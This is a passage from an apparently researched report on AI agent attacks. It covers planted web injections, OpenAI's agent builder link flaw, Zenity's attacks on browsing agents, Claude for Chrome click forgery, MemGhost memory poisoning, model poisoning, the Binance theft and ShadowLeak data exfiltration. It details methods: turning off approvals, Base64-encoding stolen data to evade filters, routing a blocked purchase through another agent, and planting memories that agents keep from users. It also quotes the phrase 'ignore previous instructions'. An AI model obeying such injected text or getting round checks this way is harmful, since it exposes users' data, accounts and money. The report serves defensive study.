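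The Maps keys seem to be a separate finding rather than the last step of a chain, since anyone who decrypts the traffic from their own copy of the app could see them. If the retailer had not restricted the keys' use, a stranger could run up charges on its account.

Gateways inspect the text entering and leaving a model. Tool calls and their results pass between the program and the model, so a gateway placed there can inspect both. Rein argues that companies rely too much on gateways, but its claim that a gateway can't see tool calls or the content an agent retrieves is too broad. The claim applies better to a setup like this retailer's, where an outside search service handles retrieval and a gateway in front of the whole assistant would see only the shopper's question and the final answer.

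Rein reported the flaws on 13 March and said the retailer still hadn't fixed them when Rein published its report on 16 July. Rein didn't name the retailer, so outsiders can't check whether the flaws existed or whether they remained unfixed.

### A ChatGPT link that created an agent

OpenAI's workspace agents can run on a schedule and use services that an employee has connected to ChatGPT, such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive. The employee describes the desired agent in a chat, and an AI builder sets it up. In June 2026 Zenity Labs, part of a company that sells security for agents, found that a link to ChatGPT could contain this description, and that the builder acted on it as soon as the page opened. A single click was enough if the victim was logged in, had access to workspace agents and had at least one connected service.

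This type of flaw is called cross-site request forgery, in which a link or web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user never intended. Such an attack usually gets the attacker a single action, but this one produced an agent that kept working for the attacker. In Zenity's test, the builder connected the victim's services, turned off approval for actions in Outlook and published the agent. It also set up overlapping hourly schedules so that the agent checked the victim's mailbox every five minutes for new instructions from the attacker. In further tests, Zenity Labs had the agent find salary data and a password, and send colleagues a phishing message from the victim's Teams account.

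The builder followed Zenity's blunt instructions, whereas Copilot had refused Cato's direct order. A likely reason is that the builder received Zenity's text as the employee's own message, while Copilot found Cato's in a retrieved email. Training a model to put its user's wishes above outside text doesn't help if the application presents the attacker's text as the user's.

The approval setting failed for a similar reason. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) states that actions that make changes need human approval by default, but that an agent's author can change this setting. The link gave the attacker the author's role. Administrators can also disable particular actions for the whole workspace, which is a stronger limit because an agent's author can use only the actions that administrators have enabled.

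OpenAI fixed the flaw four days after Zenity reported it. According to Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026), OpenAI removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity also criticised the builder for letting the same chat change the approval settings, but does not mention a fix for that. If the builder still works this way, an attacker who finds another way to put text into the chat could turn approvals off again.

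### A genuine sender with someone else's instruction

ServiceNow's record manager received its task through the Orchestrator during an administrator's session. The retailer's backend received text through its own search field, and OpenAI's builder received a message from an employee's logged-in browser. In each case the receiving software correctly identified where the request came from, but could not determine from that who had written the instruction. This is the confused deputy problem again, and delegation makes it harder to notice. The first ServiceNow agent read the hostile text in a ticket with a named author, but a later agent may receive only a request to copy some text, which looks like any other request from another agent.

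Stronger proof of the sender's identity would not have helped there, but it does help against BodySnatcher, a different flaw that Costello found in ServiceNow. AppOmni explains that an attacker could combine a secret shared across the whole platform with someone's email address to pose as that person and start agents in their name, without needing to inject a prompt. The Hacker News (2026) reports that on 30 October 2025 ServiceNow deployed a fix to most of the systems it hosts.

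ServiceNow could fix BodySnatcher because the sender was an impostor. In the ticket attack, the administrator and both agents were genuine. To refuse the copy, the record manager would have needed information showing that the request began in a ticket whose author could not read the confidential ticket. The system would have to track the origin of the text and pass that information on with the task.

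## Hidden instructions on the open web and attacks on browsing agents

Anyone can publish a web page containing hostile text and wait for an agent to read it, whereas planting such text in a ServiceNow ticket requires an account at the company. Researchers staged most of the attacks described so far. In 2026, several teams searched archived web pages and security product alerts to find out how often other people attempt such attacks.

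### What scans of the web found

Google published its search in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion pages a month, mostly static pages such as blogs and forums. The archive leaves out most social media because it skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Google first searched for stock phrases, such as commands for a model to disregard its earlier instructions. Most of the matches came from articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the page around it. People then checked the results.

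Much of what remained was harmless or self-interested. Some site owners told AI assistants to write in a silly style or to add useful context to a summary. Others wanted assistants to recommend their business, or tried to keep agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Malicious instructions, which tried to steal data or delete files, increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no counts, so we can't tell how many more cases that means. Most of the people behind these attempts seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, and few used the data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

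In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion addresses, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, about one page in 124,000. Site operators had placed four fifths of these injections on their own sites, and only 220 came from visitors' comments and posts. Adding results from two search engines for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. Only 13 of those were attempts to extract data, and four of the 13 targeted secrets other than the system prompt. The most common wording was an instruction to return random numbers. Thousands more were defensive, for example forbidding AI systems to reuse someone's personal details.

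The security company Forcepoint published ten examples from live sites in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a hidden comment that gave a PayPal link, an amount of $5,000 and the steps for completing the payment. Another page's metadata (information for machines rather than readers) directed agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. Sewani concludes from the detail in the PayPal comment that its author meant it for immediate use. The comment was clearly aimed at agents that can make payments, but Sewani does not report that any agent paid.

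Several of Forcepoint's other examples look more like jokes or puzzles than crime. One asks for a poem about corn, one is labelled "AI funnies", and one tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual term for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. Sewani also sees shared wording across sites as a sign of organised tools. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of injections, but people can copy a well-known phrase without being organised. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint, which sells a product that blocks such pages, found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

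### What Check Point's detections count

Security products, by contrast, inspect text already on its way to an AI application. Check Point's *AI Has Crossed From Assistant to Operator* (2026) reports that detections of long, malicious injection texts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026. *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) adds that detections approached 1% of all prompts Check Point observed.

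SmarterArticles describes these as detections of indirect prompt injection. Check Point says more cautiously that the growth is "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine. A long hostile text could also come from a user who pastes it into a chat. A detection only means Check Point's software flagged something. The number rises if attackers send more, but also if the company gains customers, changes its detection rules or flags customers' tests of their own defences. Check Point sells protection against these attacks, and it gives its headline figure as a ratio without the underlying counts.

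*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection against agents by August, though this doesn't show that anyone has fallen victim to them. The report fits Google's expectation that attacks will grow as agents become more valuable targets and automation makes attacks cheaper.

### Planted text and successful attacks

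A web scan shows only that the PayPal comment exists. For someone to lose $5,000, an agent would have to visit the page and pass the hidden comment to its model, and the model would have to follow the instructions. The agent would also need access to a funded account, and both the application and the user would have to fail to stop the payment.

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models follow such text by having 13 models summarise web pages that contained injections, over 5,200 trials. Compliance reached 8% for smaller models that received the page as plain text. It fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure, which helps a model identify text in comments or hidden fields. Many of the injections would only have spoiled the summary.

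These rates are reassuring only about the text that the scans found. The scans searched for known phrases, so they would have missed something like the EchoLeak email, which read like ordinary office guidance and never mentioned AI. Nobody knows how many well-disguised injections like that are on the web. The crude phrases that are easiest to count are also the ones that models have most often learned to ignore.

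### Why the same-origin policy does not stop a browsing agent

A browsing agent reads web pages and acts on them by clicking, typing and following links. Some agents run in browsers built around them, such as Perplexity's Comet, and others run as extensions to existing browsers. AI Central's *Open Sesame!* puts downloads of Anthropic's extension, Claude for Chrome, at more than seven million.

These agents work inside the user's sessions. When Mara logs in to her bank, the bank gives her browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each later request to identify her. The browser also sends the cookie when an agent in it makes a request, so the bank treats the agent's clicks as Mara's.

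Browsers normally keep websites apart through the same-origin policy, which stops a script from one origin from reading pages of another. An origin is the combination of a page's scheme (such as https), host name and port. A script on a news site therefore can't read Mara's bank balance in the next tab. But an agent can read the news site, follow an instruction it finds there, open the bank's page and read the balance. The browser treats this as a user moving between two sites, which the policy allows.

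*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tests how this can give an attacker lasting access. In one example, a user asks an agent to read an update on a billing system and summarise the next steps. The attacker has added a note saying the work can't continue until someone clears an access review, and that the agent should choose the default positive option. The review link leads to a consent page on another site, where the agent can approve access that the user never mentioned. No script crosses between the sites. The note resembles the false business requirement in ReLeak, and a scan for stock phrases would probably miss it.

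Attackers can automate the search for wording that works. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) adapted TAP, a program that keeps revising an attack, to find page text that makes an agent carry data from one site to another.

### Zenity's attacks on five browsing agents

Zenity, whose researchers built the ChatGPT link that created an agent, presented attacks on five browsing agents at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. They hid instructions in calendar invitations, emails, social media posts and web pages. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* and Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* report these results:

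| Agent | What the researchers made it do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Atlas | Message every contact in a WhatsApp account; make private GitHub repositories public |
| Claude's browser extension | Send phishing emails; log in with one-time codes taken from the user's email |
| Perplexity's Comet | Take over a PC; steal the passwords in a 1Password account |
| Copilot in Microsoft Edge | Visit a site that ran malware |
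| Gemini in Google Chrome | Delete computers rented from Amazon's cloud service |

The WhatsApp attack began when the user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter. The sign-up page contained instructions for the agent to open WhatsApp and send everyone the same invitation, so the attack could spread to anyone who gave the invitation to a similar agent. According to Gulf News, Atlas's filters checked only for threats in English, which suggests that the researchers wrote the instructions in another language. The researchers also told Atlas that it was in a test environment with fake WhatsApp users.

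In another test, Atlas put a tablet in the user's Amazon basket, but OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase. The researchers then had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to complete it, and Rufus did so without any injected text. As with ServiceNow's agents, one agent got round its limits by passing the task to another.

Zenity told OpenAI about its findings in January. OpenAI replied that prompt injection was an area of active research and that it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year. It had also announced that it would retire Atlas. Perplexity fixed the flaw that let Comet take over a PC. SC Media reports that only Google patched everything Zenity reported to it, while the other companies said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or didn't consider them worth fixing.

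The two reports disagree about which agent did best. SC Media favours Gemini in Chrome, while Gulf News says the researchers found Atlas the best protected. Neither gives success rates, so these demonstrations aren't enough to rank the products.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

A few weeks earlier, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, gathered four pieces of research from about ten days in July and argued that they revealed the same flaw. All four concern systems that people trust with their data or code, but their causes and fixes differ. One cause was an ordinary programming mistake in Claude for Chrome.

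The mistake followed an earlier flaw, ClaudeBleed, which the security company LayerX disclosed in May. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on claude.ai, including scripts injected by other extensions. LayerX showed that an extension with no special permissions could use this to give Claude any instruction, such as sharing a private Google Drive file. Anthropic released a patch on 6 May that added requests for permission. AI Central reports that LayerX bypassed the patch within three hours by switching Claude to the mode in which it acts without asking.

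Anthropic then limited outside callers to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. Claude for Chrome loads a task when it detects a click on a particular button on claude.ai. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check. Manifold Security showed that six lines of code could create the button and click it. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) reports the researchers' view that Anthropic had restricted which tasks a caller could request but not who could request them.

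By default, the user must approve the task before Claude reads anything, and Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10. If the user has turned on "Act without asking", the task runs without approval, and the rating rises to 9.6. In either mode, the attacker must first get a rogue extension into the victim's browser. Manifold demonstrated that a script could start the task, but not that the email reaches an attacker.

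This attack is closer to cross-site request forgery, the type of flaw in OpenAI's agent builder, than to indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classifies it. Anthropic wrote the prompts, and the attacker supplies only a false click. One line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts can fix the flaw, whereas there is no such simple fix for a model being misled.

Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which was not yet fully fixed. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, and found that the extension still accepted scripted clicks. No patch had appeared by 14 July. Manifold had also found that a setting in the URL of Claude's side panel could turn off all permission checks. Anthropic replied that only the extension can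 apply this setting, for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended, and The Hacker News agrees that outsiders currently have no direct way to use it.

Fixing the click flaw would leave Claude with the same access to the user's accounts. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, distinguishes bugs, which a vendor can patch, from the authority an agent has while it works. A company that checks only for unpatched bugs would miss its exposure to hostile pages and emails.

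### False memories planted by email

Many agents keep a memory between conversations, often as text files of facts and preferences that the program adds to the model's input at the start of each session. An attacker who gets a false statement into that memory can influence later work without sending anything more. If an email made Mara's assistant note that Northfield had changed its bank account, nothing would look wrong that day. Weeks later, when she asked for help with a payment, the assistant would treat the new account as an established fact.

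*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the second of the July attacks, which used a system called MemGhost to write such emails. The attacker can send only one email and never sees how the victim's agent responds. To succeed, the email has to make the agent save the false memory, keep the agent from mentioning it to the user, and affect a later session.

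The team trained MemGhost on their own copy of a typical agent. They scored each email by multiplying two numbers, one for how well the agent saved the memory and one for how well its reply hid this. An email that planted nothing therefore scored zero, even if the reply revealed nothing. They added a small constant to the second number so that an email that planted the memory still scored above zero when the reply revealed it, and training could improve on it. MemGhost first learned from successful emails that another model had found by trial and error, then from the scores of its own attempts.

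On 56 new cases, it succeeded at all three steps this often:

| Model running the agent | Agent checks email on a schedule | User asks it to check email |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% |

Scheduled checks help the attacker because the agent often sends the user no message and so has fewer chances to mention the change. Five handwritten attacks, including "ignore previous instructions", never worked against either model. A low success rate for the phrases that scanners find on the web is therefore weak evidence of what a trained attacker can do.

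MiniMax-M2.5, a weaker model, gave some protection by accident. When the user asked it to check email, it saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but the whole attack succeeded in only 21.4% because the model described its work so fully. The attack is harder to notice when an agent reports less to its user.

The test was in some ways easier than a real attack. Each case included a later question that called for the false memory, while a real attacker would have to wait for one. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that users don't inspect the memory files, which is probably true of most people. They tested the products from outside and used language models to judge success. The attack did not exploit a bug that one vendor could patch. Agents are supposed to remember useful things from emails, so a developer who turned that off would lose much of the reason for having a memory.

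Attackers can also plant instructions in an agent's memory. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that leaves a dormant instruction in memory, which activates and leaks data only when the user later discusses a sensitive subject such as money. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on a Forcepoint analysis in which hidden text on a web page is stored as a fact that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write to memory, and nine weaknesses in models, system prompts and software that let attackers exploit those channels. Removing the hostile email or page doesn't undo the attack, because the agent keeps its own copy in memory.

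### A poisoned model and changing connectors

The third July attack altered the model itself. Katie Paxton-Fear took an open-weight model, which anybody can download and modify, and used ten malicious training examples to make it produce code that let an attacker run commands remotely. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026) puts the cost at under $100. A victim would have to download the altered model, but the attacker would then not need to plant text on any page the model reads, so checking web pages and emails for injections wouldn't reveal the problem.

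The fourth item was a study of connectors, which link Claude and ChatGPT to outside services such as Slack or Dropbox. It involved no attack. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found that 931 changed. They gained 1,686 tools, and 21 connectors that could only read data gained tools that create, edit or delete it. In Claude, the connector for Miro, an online whiteboard, went from one tool that could make changes to fifteen. The nine-minute figure is based on every change across both catalogues, so a company with a handful of connectors would see far fewer. PromptArmor sells monitoring for these changes.

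These were presumably normal product updates, but they can invalidate a security review. A company might let an agent read untrusted web pages because its connectors can't send or alter anything, and an update could remove that protection without anyone at the company deciding to. The study also recorded 1,127 rewritten tool descriptions. A client that blocks every changed description to guard against the switch in the WhatsApp demonstration would also stop many legitimate updates, and someone would have to review each one.

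## The Binance theft: an internal AI tool abused through a compromised computer

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in what may be the largest financial theft ever. Nine days earlier, they had used one of Binance's internal AI tools to help them take over the computers of two engineers who worked on its wallets. They reached the tool from a third employee's work computer, which they already controlled. Nobody has reported that they used prompt injection, such as hiding text in a web page to get a model to obey it.

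Binance posted its initial findings on X on 3 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* quotes them at length, including Binance's labels for the engineers (A, B and C). Binance is the only source for what happened inside its network, and it says outside security firms will review its conclusions.

### The tampered installer and the false job interview

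Engineer A worked on the Wallet DevOps team, which maintains the systems behind Binance's wallet software. In June, while looking for a popular AI coding tool, A clicked a malicious search advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. Binance's security team noticed something odd, replaced the computer and changed A's credentials. By then the attackers had learned A's role and who A's colleagues were.

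In September someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine job site, where B's profile mentioned Binance. A supposed HR representative interviewed B by live video and shared a social media account full of personal photos to build trust. Near the end of a second interview, the "chief executive" of a nonexistent company told B to download a coding assignment onto a work computer. Setting up the assignment ran hidden code. According to Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026), this code replaced pyenv, a tool for managing Python versions, with a malicious copy.

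Binance said the security software on B's computer had missed this "zero-day malware". The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann replied that there is no such thing. A zero-day is normally a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix. In Dormann's view, attackers persuaded two Binance employees to run malware, and a scanner failed to recognise it. The objection is fair, because a company can keep strangers' code off its work computers, whereas it can't patch an unknown flaw.

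### What Binance has and hasn't said about the AI tool

On 20 October the attackers used B's computer and the internal AI tool to gain control of two more computers, belonging to Engineer A and to Engineer C, who wrote wallet software. (Binance was describing the engineers' computers, although some press accounts say "wallets".) The attackers found a token on A's computer, which was presumably the replacement from June. The token was a stored credential that let its holder deploy containers, which are packaged programs that run on a company's servers.

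Binance's initial report gives little more detail about the tool. It omits the tool's name, its permissions, the commands the attackers gave it and what it logged. Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) noted on 4 November that the report doesn't specify which of the tool's functions the attackers abused. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* refers to a flaw in the tool, but the Binance statement it quotes mentions only "compromised internal AI tooling".

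That phrase could cover several quite different attacks. These are possibilities that fit the published facts, not findings:

| What the attackers may have done | What the model would have done | Main repair |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the tool, as Engineer B, to do something on colleagues' computers | Obeyed an apparently legitimate user | Narrow the tool's permissions |
| Copied credentials that the tool stored | Nothing | Store fewer credentials and limit each one |
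| Exploited a bug in the software around the model | Possibly nothing | Fix the bug |
| Used the tool to plant text that colleagues' AI assistants later read | Followed an indirect prompt injection | Limit what an assistant can do after reading such text |

The first would be the clearest case of tool abuse, and an attacker who controlled B's computer would need no further trickery. The second has a close precedent in the October attack on LiteLLM, where the attacker took a GitHub token from the company's agent platform without deceiving an agent.

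The logs might settle the question if they recorded both the requests and the resulting actions. IT Home's *全球最大加密货币盗窃案* (2026) reports that the attackers removed traces after replacing the development tool on B's computer, but not whether they also removed records of the AI tool's use. Press accounts of Binance's report mention no alert on 20 October. If the AI tool logged the attackers' requests under B's name, those requests may have looked like B's normal work.

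### From a deployment token to the hot wallets

Exchanges keep some of their customers' funds in "hot" wallets, which stay online so that customers can withdraw money. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) explains that a signing system normally checks each withdrawal against the exchange's rules and then signs it with the wallet's key. Anyone who controls that system can move money without seeing the key.

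Between 17:15 and 19:56 on 29 October, the attackers logged on to C's computer, used the credentials stolen from A to deploy a container, and started a malicious script. Binance's preliminary finding is that they then had unauthorised access to the signing service. TRM Labs, which analyses blockchains, also inferred from public records that Binance's own system had signed the transfers, because the attackers drained funds on nine blockchains with ordinary signed transactions.

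The first transfers began at 20:05 UTC, when five wallets started sending out a total of 233.46 million XRP, worth about $296 million. Most of the money was gone within about 20 minutes. Finance.ua's *Binance опублікувала попередній звіт щодо пограбування* reports that Binance received an internal alert after the large transfers started, and that another 18,270 bitcoin left as its investigation began.

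Suspending withdrawals did not stop the losses. The attackers had also used EIP-7702, an Ethereum mechanism that lets an account give some of its powers to a program on the blockchain. They gave a program they controlled those powers over one of Binance's hot wallets. The permission was on the blockchain, outside Binance's withdrawal system. Binance could not revoke it immediately with a single key, because it splits control of its wallet keys among several parties. It had to design a special procedure and revoked the permission at 00:10 UTC the next day.

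Binance says it and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion. It has promised to cover the losses itself, and by 31 October it had replaced 98% of the affected tokens. That percentage measures replacement, not recovery from the thieves, according to Điện tử & Ứng dụng's *Binance công bố điều tra sơ bộ* (2026), which also notes that Binance's report does not conclude that AI carried out the transfers.

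The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October and linked the theft to the activity it calls TraderTraitor, which it also holds responsible for the $1.5 billion theft from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, law enforcement had seen members of the group converting the stolen assets into ether, Ethereum's currency. TRM also attributes the theft to North Korea with high confidence. North Korea denies it, and The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Kim Jong-un's sister called the FBI's claims a "grave political provocation".

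### Why analysts saw no sign of AI

The day after the theft, The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) reported that there was no evidence of AI in the attack. Goncalo Magalhaes, head of security at Immunefi, saw no sign of it either. Binance disclosed the tool's role four days later.

The analysts had judged the available evidence reasonably. IBTimes UK's *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack May Have Started With One Engineer's Laptop* (2026) reports that on 30 October Binance was describing a possibly compromised laptop, a service container and unauthorised withdrawals. Outsiders were soon watching the transfers on public blockchains. The Straits Times' *Over sleepless nights, Binance fought to contain hack* describes a security researcher contacting the issuer of a stolen currency about half an hour after the theft began. But outside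 analysts could not see the attackers using the AI tool inside Binance's network.

Magalhaes and others were also discussing a different problem, attackers who use AI to find weaknesses or write convincing messages. Nothing published since shows that Binance's attackers did either, but Binance disclosed that they had used the company's own AI.

The four days matter for anyone counting AI incidents, because if Binance had stopped at its first account, the theft would have been recorded as the result of a compromised laptop, with no mention of AI. Companies rarely publish as much as Binance did, and such omissions may explain some of the gap between how experts rate AI threats and how many incidents they can cite.

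### Was the AI tool the only novelty?

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, thinks the attack was new because the victim had AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal describes everything else as conventional: a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. None of these steps needed an AI model. Cybore has a commercial interest in drawing attention to fake interviews because it makes a system that detects suspicious activity in Zoom calls, but Segal's list matches the published account.

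Most of the attack is also familiar from earlier North Korean operations. Help Net Security mentions Operation Dream Job, a long-running campaign in which the Lazarus group poses as recruiters. The final step resembled the Bybit theft, where the approval layer also failed. AI played a small part in June because A was looking for an AI coding tool, but a popular video editor could have worked as bait too.

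The claim that the tool was the *only* novelty is a little too strong. Segal's list leaves out the Ethereum permission, which is a less familiar technique than a false recruiter and let the theft continue after Binance had suspended withdrawals. Segal also calls this the first large incident in which the public record raises the question of what attackers can do with a victim's AI tools. That claim depends on the word "large", because attackers had tried to use developers' own agents through the tampered Trivy extension months earlier, and the attack on LiteLLM's agent platform came the same month as the Binance theft.

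Without knowing what the tool could do, nobody outside Binance can tell whether it made the theft possible or just saved the attackers some time. Attackers routinely move from one compromised computer to others on the same network, which security engineers call lateral movement. These attackers knew whom they wanted to reach, and they could have sent A a malicious file from B's account. Binance's co-founder Changpeng Zhao says the campaign appears to have targeted hundreds of employees and systems, so the attackers would probably have kept trying. But the tool may have been the only connection between B's computer and the wallet team.

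### Permissions that pass to whoever controls the computer

Giving an AI tool only the permissions of the employee using it, as ServiceNow does with its agents, does not protect against an intruder on that employee's computer, because the tool treats the intruder as the employee.

The attackers got from Engineer B's machine to the machines of two wallet engineers, even though B was looking at a coding test and didn't run Binance's wallets. B's account may already have had more access than B's job required, and the tool inherited it. Or the tool may have had access that B lacked, which would have given every user, and anyone impersonating a user, a way around the normal limits. A bug could also explain it. The first two explanations call for different fixes, because reducing B's permissions would achieve little if the tool had its own.

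The evidence about inherited permissions is clearer for the deployment token, which worked for whoever held it, even from C's computer. The container it deployed gave the attackers a path to the signing service. Liam Salsi of Talion Cyber Security told ITPro it was "astounding" that a few compromised laptops could lead to such a large transaction. A token limited to systems that could not reach the signing service would have stopped the attackers at this point, whatever they had done with the AI tool.

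Asking the user to approve risky actions would have helped less here than against the ServiceNow ticket attack, because the attackers might have been able to approve the request themselves on B's computer. Requiring a second person's approval helps only if the attackers don't control that person's device. The Binance attackers eventually controlled three engineers' computers, and LiteLLM's attacker had used two stolen tokens to give both approvals for a malicious release.

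A filter for injected text might also have found nothing, since a request from B's computer would have appeared to come from B. No injection has been reported, but Binance hasn't explained how the attackers used the tool, so injection remains possible. The case also doesn't show how well the model resists hostile text. The theft doesn't belong in a count of prompt injection incidents unless Binance publishes evidence that an injection took place.

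### The rebuilt tool and the precautions around it

Binance says it has rebuilt the AI tool, the tool's access controls and the affected wallet system. It also replaced the compromised computers, cancelled the engineers' credentials and tokens, and tightened controls on devices and the wallet service. Rebuilding the access controls suggests that the tool had allowed too much, although a cautious company might do the same after any break-in.

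Binance has also expanded its use of AI to detect unusual behaviour. The June incident is a reason for caution, because Binance detected the anomaly and the attackers still came back through someone else. Better detection would help most if it covered what the AI tool does on other people's machines. Binance has not said whether its detection covers this, and it is keeping some of its new measures private.

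Segal advises running unfamiliar code only in a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. That would have kept the fake assignment away from B's real computer and the AI tool. Segal points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview has a reason to stay quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job on a company laptop. Segal doesn't know whether this happened at Binance, but recommends that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who comes forward.

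## ShadowLeak: what security logs record and what they miss

Binance's AI tool was internal, so Binance could presumably decide what the tool logged. Many companies instead use an assistant that runs on the provider's servers. In September 2025 the security company Radware published an attack called ShadowLeak, in which ChatGPT read a user's mailbox and sent personal data from it to an attacker. The data left from OpenAI's servers, without passing through the user's computer or company network.

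### How Deep Research leaked a mailbox

Deep Research is a ChatGPT mode that OpenAI launched in February 2025. The user asks a question, and an agent spends five to thirty minutes reading web pages and documents before writing a report. Users can connect it to Gmail, which gives it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test mailbox containing an HR email with an employee's name and address, and an email from the attacker that appeared to concern a company restructuring. The attacker's email contained a request for any assistant reading it to look up the employee at the attacker's web address. An attacker can hide such a request from the human reader, for example in white text on a white background. When the user asked Deep Research to study the day's emails about new employees, the agent read both messages, added the employee's details to the attacker's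 web address and opened it. The user saw no link or image and did not have to approve anything.

Radware needed several attempts to get this far. Deep Research refused a plain request to send personal data, and refused again when the email claimed the user had asked for this. When it accepted the task, it treated the web address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and learned that one opened web addresses directly. They also used the reasoning that ChatGPT displayed to see where each attempt failed. Telling the agent to use that tool and retry after errors got some requests through, but often without the data.

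The last change made the agent encode the details in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The email described this as a security measure, although anyone can reverse it. According to Radware, the model encoded the details first, so the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string.

This version worked in 100% of repeated tests, but Radware does not say how many tests it ran. Radware's advisory of the same title, *ShadowLeak* (2025), reports that a simpler instruction with a plainer address worked about half the time. Both figures come from tests that favoured the attacker, because the mailbox held the data the attacker wanted and the user's question led the agent to both messages. A real attacker would have to guess what was in the mailbox and wait for a suitable question.

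Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI confirmed receiving the report, and Radware said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because Radware could not see the requests leaving OpenAI's servers either.

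### Two repairs to the way ChatGPT opened links

OpenAI then restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it had received them. On 26 September Radware reported a way around this restriction. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a trick much like CamoLeak's, in which ChatGPT opens a separate address for each letter or digit of the secret. OpenAI fixed this second flaw on 16 December.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter rule. An agent may open an address automatically only if a separate web crawler with no access to users' conversations has already found that exact address on the public web. An address containing details from someone's private email is very unlikely to pass. If the address is not in the crawler's index, the agent looks for another site or the user gets a warning. OpenAI calls this Safe Url and also applies it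 to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

The rule protects against secrets written into a URL. In principle, an attacker could still publish one page for each letter, wait for the crawler to index them all, and read a secret from the order of visits. OpenAI would need another check to catch that, and it describes the rule as one layer among several.

### Where a company's sensors were looking

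Suppose Mara's company had been using Deep Research that summer, and the attacker had sent the email to her. A company normally uses several products to watch for data theft, each monitoring a different part of its systems.

| Sensor | What it normally records | Why ShadowLeak looked normal or left no record |
|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | The sender, subject, links and attachments of incoming email | The message looked like office business and had no attachment |
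| Endpoint software | Programs, files and connections on Mara's computer | Her browser had ChatGPT open, and the agent itself ran on OpenAI's computers |
| Web proxy | Sites that employees' browsers visit | It recorded a visit to ChatGPT, but OpenAI's servers made the visit to the attacker's site |
| Data-loss prevention | Confidential text and files leaving the company's devices or network | The data went from Google to OpenAI through an approved connection, then straight to the attacker |
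| Identity log | Logins, and permissions that users give to applications | Mara had logged in normally and had earlier allowed ChatGPT to read her Gmail |
| Application log | Gmail's record of access, and ChatGPT's record of the conversation | Gmail recorded an approved application reading mail, while the ChatGPT record depended on what OpenAI logged and shared |

EchoLeak was slightly more visible to the web proxy and endpoint software than ShadowLeak, because the victim's own browser requested the image that carried the data. In ShadowLeak, the company's network never contacted the attacker's site, so even a strict list of permitted websites would not have helped.

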